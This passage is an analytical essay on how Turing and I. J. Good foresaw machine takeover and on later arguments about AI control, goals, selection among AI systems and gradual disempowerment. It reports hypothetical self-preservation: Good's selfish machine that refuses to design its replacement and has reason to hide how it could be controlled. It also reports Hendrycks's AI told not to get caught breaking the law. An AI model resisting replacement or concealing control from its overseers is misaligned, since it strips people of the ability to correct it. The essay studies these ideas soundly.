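But experience could shape what Good's machines find rewarding without a teacher. Good suggested that if an automaton could detect that it had found a better way to classify its experiences, it could "reward" itself by reinforcing the procedures that had worked. He compared this to a child's pleasure in understanding things, which he remembered from the age of three. In the 1962 essay, he suggested that such a machine might test whether the things it has put in one class also resemble each other in ways it hadn't used to sort them. For example, a machine that groups animals by their feathers and then finds that the feathered ones all lay eggs has grounds to reinforce whatever led it to look at feathers.

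This trains a tendency into the machine, as Turing's two keys do. But Turing's schoolmaster decides when to press the keys, while Good's automaton gives itself some of the rewards, so its teacher would have less control over what it comes to value. The designer still chooses the test, which Good thought had to include a preference for simple hypotheses.

Good's clearest example of a stated aim, the "aim of serving human beings", comes right after he describes the explosion in the lecture. He said that the machines' handling of the problem would decide between "a Utopia" and "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give them this aim. No other passage in the three texts ties catastrophe so directly to the machines' aims. Good must have thought that machines without this aim might exterminate us, though he doesn't say what aim they would have instead or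 what they would gain by doing so.

He also does not say how to give such machines an aim. He expected an efficient one to combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks, roughly as a person combines a conscious and an unconscious mind. An engineer could write "serve human beings" into the computer's program, but the networks would acquire their tendencies from reinforcement, so that instruction might have little effect on them.

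In the 1962 essay, Good wrote that machines must be "properly 'motivated'" to make useful political and economic suggestions. He considered the objection that this is impossible because machines feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. The missile example, like the torpedo of Rosenblueth and colleagues, answers the objection that a machine without feelings can't be motivated. It is less helpful for explaining how to motivate a machine properly, because a heat-seeking missile will follow the engine of a bomber or an airliner, and someone has to make sure it follows the right one.

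The machines in this essay mostly give advice. Good called them oracles and joked that people would accept their suggestions if these were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Low-grade robots would do the physical work on people's orders, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines, so it is unclear whether people or the main machines would prevail if they disagreed. Good wanted there to be a single oracle eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if the first two were American and Russian, they would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. He welcomed this as a possible route to world government, but he doesn't explain how the United Nations would take control of a machine formed by the oracles' own decision.

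Good came closest to the idea of a machine with its own interests when he considered one that refuses to build its replacement. In 1962 he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. In 1965 he attributed the idea to a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. Both times he replied that the machine could improve itself, by becoming larger or, in 1965, by "acquiring new equipment", until it had changed out of all recognition.

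"Selfish" and "egotistical" describe a motive but not its cause. The machine might have a trained tendency to protect itself, or it might merely behave as if it wanted to survive. It must be able to foresee that a better machine would displace it, which a homing missile cannot do. It needn't have a utility function, because anything that reliably rejects designs for its own replacement would cause the same difficulty. The story also leaves open whether the machine values its job for its own sake or for what the job lets it do. In the latter case, the story is an early example of instrumental convergence, in which self-preservation is a means to some other end.

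Good's reply works if the machine cares about continuing to exist and doesn't mind changing. A machine that wanted to stay as it is would refuse the first improvement. One that accepts change could add a tenth to its capacity at each step and have nearly eleven times its original capacity after 25 steps, though no single step would turn it into a different machine.

Good's reply addresses only whether selfishness would prevent the explosion, and it makes the question of control harder. A machine that won't give up its job has a reason not to tell people how to control it, since they might use that knowledge to dismiss it. In the 1962 essay, Good writes of "permitting" such a machine to improve itself. In 1965 he no longer mentions permission, and an egotistical machine simply acquires equipment. He discusses this machine in the paragraph after the docility condition but doesn't connect the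 two.

In his 1965 paper, Good stated no new aim, but he did suggest how reinforcement might work physically. Tiny radio transmitters and receivers would replace the wires between artificial neurons. A connection would be stronger when the receiver was tuned more exactly to the transmitter, and positive reinforcement would improve the tuning. Any docility the machine had would presumably be in the tuning, like everything else it had learned.

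### Where expected utility comes in

None of these remarks describes a machine as having a utility function, although Good had been working with utility theory for years. In "Rational Decisions" (1952) he treated maximising expected utility as the rule of rational behaviour. He also proposed that a firm could get its experts to report the probabilities they really believed by paying each expert according to the logarithm of the probability he had given to the outcome that occurred.

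Suppose the fee is £100 times the base-2 logarithm of twice the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurs, and he believes there is a 70 per cent chance of rain. If he says 70 per cent, he gets £49 if it rains and loses £74 if it stays dry, an average gain of £12. If he says 90 per cent, he gets £85 or loses £232, an average loss of £10. Any figure other than 70 per cent gives him a lower average fee, so a forecaster who maximises his expected fee tells the truth.

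The docility condition requires the machine to tell the truth about how to control it, just as the firm needs the forecaster to tell the truth. Good didn't propose a payment that would make the machine do so. The forecaster's fee works because he wants money and the firm decides whether he gets any. An ultraintelligent machine might not want what its employer offers, and the employer might not be able to control whether the machine gets it.

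Expected utility appears in two places in the 1965 paper, including the passage on recognising speech, where Good mentions the "principle of rationality". He says that when a word is garbled, a machine should often keep a probability for each possible word instead of choosing one immediately, because every definite decision discards information.

For example, suppose a machine dispenses medicine from spoken orders and assigns a probability of two thirds to the word "fifty" and one third to "fifteen". If it keeps only the more likely word, it gives 50 milligrams. But suppose an overdose does 10 units of harm and an underdose does 1. Giving 50 milligrams then has an expected harm of ⅓ × 10, or about 3.3, and giving 15 has an expected harm of ⅔ × 1, or about 0.7. A machine that kept both probabilities would give 15 milligrams to minimize expected harm.

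It needs the figures 10 and 1 to do this, so in a limited sense it uses utilities. But these figures are the hospital's estimates of how bad each mistake is, and we can't infer from them what the machine would do if it could get out of the hospital. Because Good also allows for the effort of handling information, even a rational machine will sometimes do better to stop calculating and use a rougher method.

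The other place is Good's estimate of whether the machine is worth building. A writer named Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good called this sum a keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, or a million keynes. He estimated that simulating a brain would cost about $100 billion, or ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes. That was £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, which would have paid for fewer than one in 300 of the neurons.

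He then said how large a chance of success would justify spending the millikeynes. An online transcription prints the figure as "108", with a note to check the superscript. A probability can't be greater than one, so at least a minus sign is missing. The other figures give the break-even point. If *s* is the chance of success, the expected return is *s* × 1,000,000 keynes and the cost is 0.001 keynes, so the two are equal when *s* is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. A chance of 10⁻⁸ would fit the text, since the expected return would be ten times the cost, but so would any larger chance.

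This calculates expected value in money, which can stand in for expected utility only if each additional keynes is worth as much as the last. That is doubtful over a range of a million. Good also used only the positive figure, although he wrote that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain and that the human race might become redundant.

Suppose that a docile machine is worth a megakeynes, that one that isn't docile does a megakeynes of damage, and that *g* is the probability of docility. The expected return is now

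*s* × (2*g* − 1) × 1,000,000 keynes

If *g* is 0.9, the break-even chance of success rises only slightly, from 1 in a billion to 1.25 in a billion. If *g* is 0.5, the expected return is zero however likely the project is to succeed. Below 0.5, a higher chance of success makes the project worse. If the damage would be ten times the benefit, *g* has to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, for the machine to be worth building even if it cost nothing. The result depends almost entirely on *g*, and Good gave no figure for it.

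This calculation uses the utilities of the people who are choosing whether to pay for the machine. The result would be the same whether the machine had its own utility function or only trained tendencies, provided both kinds of machine were equally likely to be docile.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again stressed the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, which he expected within a few decades. He suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. The abstract does not mention a utility function or otherwise describe the machine's goals.

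In "Ethical Machines" (1982), Good described a machine that could infer consistent ethical systems from existing writings and work out their consequences. He thought an ultraintelligent machine should be able to do this, and gave this as one reason not to fear one. But a machine could work out an ethical system without following it.

A consistent ethical system also need not supply a utility function. Suppose a system forbids any risk of killing, whatever the benefit, and otherwise favours curing the sick. It ranks a cure above doing nothing, and doing nothing above a death. Continuity, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, requires some gamble between the cure and the death to be as good as doing nothing. No such gamble exists under this system, because any chance of a death makes a gamble worse than doing nothing. A machine that followed the system would be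 consistent and easy to predict, but no utility function would represent its choices.

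## The view that neither man was warning of catastrophe

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine's skill at ethics was a reason not to fear it, which hardly sounds like a prediction of disaster. Both men also said things that are more hopeful, or more playful, than their best-known lines. On one reading, Turing was making fun of people who felt threatened by machines, and Good was urging his readers to build an ultraintelligent one. If so, anyone who cites them as the first to warn that AI could destroy humanity has misunderstood their claims.

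### Turing as a satirist

Gonçalves makes the fullest case that Turing was not warning of catastrophe. He calls the takeover remarks "irony with a point" and thinks Turing aimed them at intellectuals who protected their standing by insisting that no machine could do their kind of work.

Turing was answering particular people. In October 1946 Lord Mountbatten told an audience of British radio engineers about a coming "revolution of the mind", and the term "electronic brain" reached the newspapers. Douglas Hartree, who had just given an inaugural lecture at Cambridge on calculating machines, wrote to *The Times* to object that these machines could do only what people told them to. Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, supported him. Darwin directed the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing then worked, and wrote that machines might imitate the automatic part of the brain but would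 increase the need for thought rather than replace it. Three months later Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the computer's "masters" might protect their jobs with gibberish. Gonçalves takes this as a reply to Hartree and Darwin, and thinks some of the masters must have been in the audience.

The next public quarrel came in June 1949, after the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing told *The Times* that the comparison was a little unfair, because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote in urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing, and mentioned the Erewhonians' precautions against hostile machines. The *British Medical Journal* supposed that Turing hadn't meant to be taken too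 seriously.

Gonçalves rejects both responses. He compares Turing with the philosopher David Hume, who used irony to express views on religion that his contemporaries would not have tolerated if stated plainly. He also cites Denis Williams, who knew Turing at Cambridge and wrote that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

On this account, Turing's serious point was hopeful. Each learning machine would develop through its own experience, under the care of a person rather than a state or large company. Newman remembered Turing imagining proud owners who would repeat the funny thing their machine had said that morning, as parents do with a small boy. Once such machines could do intellectual work, intellectuals would become ordinary people and power would spread more evenly. Gonçalves likens this to Percy Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound*, in which Prometheus frees himself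 from the god Jupiter and starts a bloodless revolution.

The satirical reading fits the 1947 lecture very well, since Turing openly mocks the masters there. It fits the May 1951 broadcast less well, because Turing said that we should feel humbled "as a species". He compared the danger with being overtaken by pigs or rats, which would embarrass everyone, not only intellectuals. In *A Heretical Theory* he singled out intellectuals, but only to say that they were probably wrong about losing their jobs. He then said that the machines would take control, which would mean that ordinary people lost control too.

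The evidence that individuals would own the machines is also thin, consisting largely of Newman's recollection of a joke. In May 1951 Turing thought that imitating a brain might take a computer at least a hundred times as large as Manchester's, which few households could have kept. Gonçalves concedes that power over machine intelligence now seems increasingly concentrated in a few hands.

People can mock those who fear an event and still expect it to happen. Gonçalves believes that Turing was sincere about what the machines would be able to do, and even writes that Turing "warns" of a threat in the May broadcast. His interpretation bears on whether Turing thought a takeover would be bad, but gives little reason to doubt that Turing expected one.

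### Rival portraits of Turing

The Shelley comparison began with Jefferson, Turing's opponent in the argument about sonnets. Jefferson wrote to Turing's mother in December 1954, six months after Turing's death, and described him as childlike, non-conformist and "a sort of scientific Shelley". Gonçalves thinks the comparison was more apt than Jefferson realized, because Shelley was a political radical as well as an eccentric.

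Andrew Hodges, whose biography of Turing appeared in 1983, took up Jefferson's comparison of Turing to Shelley but thought that English humour and the conventions of institutional science had "muted" the Shelley in him. Hodges also saw "a Frankenstein" in Turing, by which he meant the proud irresponsibility of pure science. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, had already complained in 1952 about the "Frankenstein nature" of the machine mind.

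Turing's plans don't fit the comparison with Frankenstein well. Frankenstein makes a creature in human form and abandons it, whereas Turing wanted to educate his machine like a child. He also hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would have the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers. A comparison by the computer scientist Drew McDermott fits better. He wrote in 2007 that Turing "was his own Mary Shelley", meaning that Turing had thought about where the work might lead.

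Copeland was the most dismissive. In *The Essential Turing* he called the visions of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff" and "now hackneyed". They may have been hackneyed by 2004, when he wrote, but that is little evidence of how seriously Turing meant them in 1951. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot found "gentle mockery" in the same passages, though with a serious edge, and thought Turing seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race. Gonçalves replies that she never asks why he would welcome it, or whether he had the whole race in mind.

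### Good's call to build the machine

The argument that Good was not warning of catastrophe rests mainly on the first sentence of his 1965 paper, where he wrote that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Someone who thought the machine would probably destroy humanity would be unlikely to begin by saying that we need it soon.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat attributes the sentence to the period when Good wrote it. Good had seen machines help to win one war, and by 1965 the world had been through the Cuban missile crisis. Good hoped that ultraintelligent machines would solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the social problems they themselves caused, and he thought that people might even come to love them. His 1962 essay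 gives two examples of the problems they would cause, neither of them close to extinction. The population would grow too large as disease disappeared, and low-grade robots would put people out of work.

But Good's opening sentence means only that we won't survive without the machine, which leaves open whether we will survive with it. Suppose that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving without the machine and a 60 per cent chance with it. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should then build the machine, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that humanity will die out anyway, perhaps because of the machine. Good gave no such figures, but he could consistently call for the machine and fear it.

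Good seems to have feared the intelligence explosion more late in life. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Virginia to talk to Good's friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about it, and she gave him a copy of a biographical note. Good had submitted the note in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, but nobody read it out at the ceremony.

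Good, writing in the third person, quoted his old opening sentence, explained that it dated from the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He called humans lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Taken literally, the substitution makes human extinction depend on building the machine, as if nothing else could kill us. Good presumably meant that the machine would probably cause extinction. He attributed the takeover to people, who will go on building machines because their rivals are doing so, and he didn't mention what goals the machines would have.

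The note is hard to check. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a short profile, confirms the 1998 award but doesn't include the passage about extinction. A longer biography from the society includes a selection of Good's sayings, but not that passage. The evidence for Good's wording is therefore Barrat's quotation from Pendleton's copy.

Barrat is sometimes careless. He writes that Good was born in 1915 and broke codes in Hut 18, while the longer biography gives 1916 and Hut 8. But the note is probably genuine, because he quotes it directly and the passage ends with a remark about man constructing "the deus ex machina in his own image", which Good had written in 1965. Virginia Tech's 2005 reissue of the 1965 paper kept "survival" in the first sentence, but a reprint of an old paper doesn't show that Good had changed his mind again.

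Good had considered the danger long before 1998. He spoke of extermination in his lecture nearly forty years earlier, and in 1970 he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. By 1998 he apparently thought the bad outcome more likely than he once had.

### Four outcomes

Much of the disagreement arises because "takeover" can suggest several outcomes that need not occur together. Machines could surpass us in intelligence without making us feel humbled, just as few people feel humbled by a pocket calculator. We could feel humbled and still be able to switch the machines off. We could lose control and live comfortably, like the horses and dogs in Butler's comparison, or we could die out.

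In the table, "asserts" means the author predicts, or at least suspects, that the outcome will follow if people build the machines. "Allows" means he raises it as a possibility or leaves clear room for it.

| Text | Machines surpass people | People feel humbled | People lose control | People die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 paper | Allows | Allows | Allows | Omits |
| Turing, May 1951 broadcast | Allows | Asserts | Allows | Omits |
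| Turing, *A Heretical Theory* | Asserts | Allows | Asserts | Omits |
| Good, 1959 lecture | Asserts | Omits | Allows | Allows |
| Good, 1965 paper | Asserts | Omits | Allows | Allows |
| Good, 1998 note | Asserts | Omits | Asserts | Asserts |

Turing never mentions human extinction in these texts. He comes closest in the May broadcast, when he speaks of pigs or rats superseding us. He seems to mean a loss of rank, because his comparison is about intelligence, though one species can also supersede another by wiping it out.

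The same broadcast contains Turing's most worried remark, that the danger from machines is "certainly something which can give us anxiety". Someone who denies that he was issuing a warning can point to what comes next. He says that speakers on this subject usually offer a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, but that he can't do so because he believes machines have no such limits. Such comfort would help people whose pride was hurt but would be useless to people who thought that machines might kill them, so the anxiety he had in mind was probably about humanity's standing.

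Yet Turing doesn't call the anxiety foolish. His phrase "danger and humiliation" suggests that he saw some danger besides the humiliation, and his only qualification is that the danger is remote, though "not astronomically remote". It is fair to call this a warning, but not a warning of extinction.

Good's 1959 lecture is much harder to reconcile with the view that neither man was warning of catastrophe. He named extermination and Utopia as the two possible results of the intelligence explosion, and he didn't say which was more likely. Someone can warn of a catastrophe without thinking it probable, and even while recommending the course that risks it.

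The entry for dying out in 1965 is the most debatable in the table. Good wrote that year that the human race might become redundant. In British usage, workers made redundant lose their jobs because their employer no longer needs them. A redundant human race might live in comfort, supported by the machines, or it might die out because the machines had no reason to keep it alive. Good didn't say which he meant. But he did think the machine's value might be negative, so he wasn't predicting only a life of leisure.

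The view is right that Turing didn't predict extinction, but wrong about Good from 1959 onwards. It is harder to say whether Turing's prediction that machines would take control describes a catastrophe, because that depends on how people would live afterwards and how much it matters that they govern themselves, neither of which Turing discussed.

### How later writers quote them

Barrat complains that people who quote Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion almost always leave out the paper's first sentence and the proviso about docility. The first sentence shows how badly Good wanted the machine, but the proviso shows that he saw a problem with it.

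An online library's page of quotations from Good keeps the first sentence but ends the last one at "ever make", with a full stop, so readers can't tell that anything is missing. The library's summary of Good's paper leaves out both. A course page at Roanoke College takes its version from Barrat's book and stops at the same point. But it then quotes Barrat's comment that the machine itself will have to tell us how to control it, so students get the idea of the proviso in Barrat's words instead of Good's.

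Other writers have kept the proviso. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but objects that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Nick Bostrom also includes it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in an extract on Bookmate, and suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky, both start from the same paragraph. It has become the standard opening for work on the subject, so readers who meet it there begin with Good's definition rather than his plea for survival.

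Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Turing and Good among earlier writers on the likelihood and consequences of an intelligence explosion. *A Heretical Theory* fits that description only because they define the explosion broadly, as a fairly rapid rise from human-level AI to systems far beyond us. Turing didn't suggest that machines would design their successors.

Quotations of Turing have been distorted more by splicing. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, presents the May broadcast as a "warning". He goes straight from the humbling of our species to the danger that can give us anxiety, without marking the cut. He leaves out the pigs and rats and the words "remote" and "millennium", which makes the danger sound much closer than it did on the radio. Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*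 uses the sentence about machines taking control to support a modern call to "seize control over our own destiny". It omits the end of the sentence, where Turing refers to *Erewhon*, so readers get no hint that he was thinking of a satirical novel.

In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), Proudfoot argues that Turing was making fun of the panic, but she runs his two 1951 talks together. She quotes his remark that the danger will almost certainly come within the next millennium, if it comes at all, and then introduces his line about the machines taking control with "And then, he said". The thousand years in the May broadcast referred to machines that might outthink us, and Turing never dated the takeover more precisely than "at some stage".

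## The view that superior intelligence is enough, whatever the machine's goals

Turing predicted that machines would outthink people and then take control, but he barely explained how outthinking people would lead to control. A comparison with other animals seems to supply the explanation. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet people decide whether gorillas have forests to live in, apparently because people are cleverer. On this view, if machines become cleverer than people, people may end up in the gorillas' position whatever the machines' goals are.

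### Gorillas and the second species

The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the term "gorilla problem" for this worry, as Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* explains. People cope with stronger animals by using spears and enclosures, banding together and outwitting them, but none of that looks promising against something cleverer. Campanella (2024) describes how, about ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the line that led to humans, a physically weaker species that went on to marginalise the gorillas.

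Russell (2022) sets out the reasoning in three steps in *If We Succeed*. People dominate the planet and its other animals because they are intelligent. They are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves. They will then face the problem of permanently controlling machines much more powerful than they are. Russell thinks Turing's prediction is a natural response to this problem. His own conclusion, that people will face the problem, is milder because they may solve it.

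Russell believes Turing imagined machines that would take control by pursuing fixed objectives that people had given them and that didn't match what is good for people. Turing's talk doesn't support this, because the machine it describes learns what to count as good and eventually revises its own rule for choosing. Russell also ends his quotation just before Turing's reference to *Erewhon*, and mentions the novel himself only as an example of banning machines.

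Russell's remedy depends on goals too. He wants machines to pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, because an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a household robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot lets her decide, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will stop it in the bad cases, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by letting her decide. If intelligence alone determined who was in control, changing the robot's objective in this way would make no difference.

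Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) and calls it the "second species" argument. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. Ngo argues that AI systems will eventually be better than people at the tasks people use to keep that control. "If they don't want to obey us", he writes, humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

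The argument depends heavily on that "if". In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo adds two premises about goals. The first is that the machines will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals, because many training environments reinforce the pursuit of goals. The second is that those goals will by default conflict with ours, because human desires are complicated and the available tools for shaping a machine's goals are inadequate.

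The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a much shorter version of the argument. His one premise is that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and his conclusion is "That's scary." He admits that the argument is very far from airtight, but he likes it as a way of prompting the right intuition. The argument also assumes that the machines are more powerful, which the comparison with gorillas was supposed to show.

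Few people, if any, argue that superior intelligence is enough whatever the machine's goals. Russell and Ngo both start from intelligence, but their arguments for catastrophe also rely on assumptions about the machine's goals.

The comparison with gorillas doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence either. People cleared forests because they wanted farmland and timber, and equally clever people who wanted nothing from the forest would have left it alone. One clever person also has little power over a gorilla at close quarters. As Ngo's wording suggests, human power comes from societies and technology. Gorillas also didn't design people, choose which ones to raise or have any way to turn them off.

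### Intelligence without a wish to rule

The best-known objection is that intelligence doesn't imply a desire for power. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complains that people who fear a takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". For Pinker, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador likewise argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They say people associate the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance. AI, they argue, never had to evolve, so it didn't develop a survival instinct.

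In *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from one of his books published by Popular Science, Pinker also objects that fear of robots treats intelligence as an all-powerful, wish-granting potion that humans have more of than animals, and that machines would have even more of. Even a machine that wanted to rule might therefore be unable to. This is a fair warning against assuming that a clever machine can do anything, but a machine could still be clever enough to rule.

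A machine could be far better than any engineer at running a national electricity grid and not care whether anyone switches it off. If it only gave advice at first, the engineers could read its plan each morning, change what they disliked and turn the machine off at night. They would still be in charge, even though it was much more intelligent than they were at everything that matters to the grid. Superior intelligence is therefore not enough for a takeover, and Pinker, LeCun and Zador are right about this.

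Now suppose the engineers let the machine control the grid directly because it reacts faster than they can. Twenty years later, everyone who knew how to balance the supply by hand has retired. The machine still has no goal of staying on, but nobody switches it off because that would black out the country. The engineers have lost most of their control, even though the machine never had the goal of taking it. The people in Butler's treatise similarly could not do without the machines that fed them.

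The objection therefore defeats the argument from intelligence, but it doesn't show that people are safe. To work, the argument needs at least one more premise, that something pushes events towards machine control. The machine's own goals could provide that push, since by instrumental convergence a machine with almost any goal might have a reason to stay switched on. But the view is meant to hold whatever the machine's goals are, so it needs a push that comes from outside the machine.

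### Selection among competing systems

One outside push is natural selection, which LeCun and Zador said AI had never undergone. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it soon will. Natural selection requires variation, traits that persist across generations, and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt systems to different jobs and restrict them differently, they will copy designs that work, and some designs will spread faster than others. He adds the premise that selection tends to favour selfish traits, and concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

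In Hendrycks's example, one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible firm tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI can do everything the first can and sometimes more, so it will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. Supervisors who haven't had to correct an AI for months will also stop checking its work, because checking costs money. Hendrycks thinks the process could be very quick, because the amount of change depends on the number of generations, and AI systems could go through many in minutes.

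In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and colleagues define a selfish trait by its effects rather than by motive, as one that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand counts as selfish in this sense, even if it is only doing what they asked. Hendrycks doesn't always use the word this way. In his 2023 paper on natural selection, he also says that selfish AIs would have no motivation to cooperate with humans and that the successful ones would seek power. In those passages he uses selection to explain how machines might come to have dangerous goals, rather than how people could lose control to machines that lack them.

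Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether selection can change the behaviour of AI systems that aren't trying to change. They set up populations of 20 agents, all running on the same language model, and gave them long multiplication and subtraction problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions the model reads before each problem. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

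In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. The agents didn't know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. In the market with fines, the share of correct answers rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, while average use fell from 309 tokens to 160.

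Differences in survival explain the second result. An agent that used 309 tokens every round would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. One that used 160 would lose 60 and last until the seventeenth. Short answers left little room for working through problems, so accuracy fell too, although the market neither rewarded nor punished it. In a control group, where the researchers removed two agents at random each round, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, possibly by chance. Accuracy fell in the token market despite rising in the control group, which is good evidence that selection caused the fall.

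This shows that competition can change machines in a way that was neither their goal nor the purpose of the market's rules. It doesn't show that competition favours machines that gain influence over people, since arithmetic gave the agents no chance to gain any. The direction of the change depended on the payments. The researchers paid as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, which few real customers would do for long. When the researchers fined mistakes, they got accurate agents.

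Selection can also produce obedience, as it did in sheepdogs, because shepherds chose which dogs to breed from. People buying AI systems might choose obedient ones too. Hendrycks replies that if even some developers build less altruistic systems, the altruistic ones will lose to them, and that humans will have less say once AI systems develop their successors. His first reply assumes that customers can't recognise the less altruistic systems or don't mind them. The second is stronger, but it assumes that people have already let AI systems choose their successors.

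*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that selection always favours selfishness. It models human and AI populations that affect each other, and assumes that selection favours whatever behaviour grows fastest over the long run when conditions vary. Under that assumption, a mixture of self-directed behaviour and behaviour that benefits humans can do better than either alone.

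Suppose quiet years alternate with years when people crack down on AI. Self-directed copies of a program quadruple in a quiet year and disappear in a crackdown. Helpful copies stay constant in number in a quiet year and double in a crackdown. Over two years, a line of only self-directed copies dies out, and a line of only helpful copies doubles. A line that produces half of each every year grows by a factor of 2.5 in the quiet year and stays the same size in the crackdown, so it ends up larger than either of the others.

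That result is only partly comforting, because half of the winning line is still self-directed. In the model, selection also favours no alignment with humans at all if "targeting accuracy" falls below a minimum. Selection can therefore supply the missing push, but only where the systems that spread best are the ones that take influence away from people. That depends on what buyers reward and governments punish.

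### Delegation and dependence

People could also lose control by giving it away. Russell himself describes a future, taken from E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people become feeble as machines take over running civilization. The machines might see the harm and offer to stand back so that people had to exert themselves. But Russell says exertion is tiring, so people might design machines that help them a little more.

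Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which isn't always what they want. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* gives the example of training a system to maximise positive feedback from its operator. As such systems spread through law enforcement, business and logistics, most people become richer and the world seems to be going very well, but the systems aren't doing what people want. Christiano adds that training may also produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. His account therefore still relies on machines that pursue either a measurable target or influence.

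Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without even that. They think the process could result "not by any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs" but from people and institutions following their own incentives. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought.
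3. As machines replace that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, machines may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their profits to influence the law.
6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

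The second step is the least obvious. Workers receive around 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending, so firms have to attend to what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

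Firms hand over decisions to AI because rivals that do so would otherwise outgrow them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that the first such rivals will be teams of people with AI assistants rather than AI systems working alone. If these teams outcompete people working unaided but their output reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values while humans are still doing part of it.

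In a hypothetical economy, firms that delegate their main decisions to machines start with 10 per cent of all business and grow by 5 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 2 per cent. If the whole economy starts at 100, after 50 years the delegating firms have grown from 10 to about 115 and the rest from 90 to about 242, so the delegating firms' share is about 32 per cent. Their share passes half after about 76 years. After 100 years they have 1,315 to the others' 652, or about 67 per cent.

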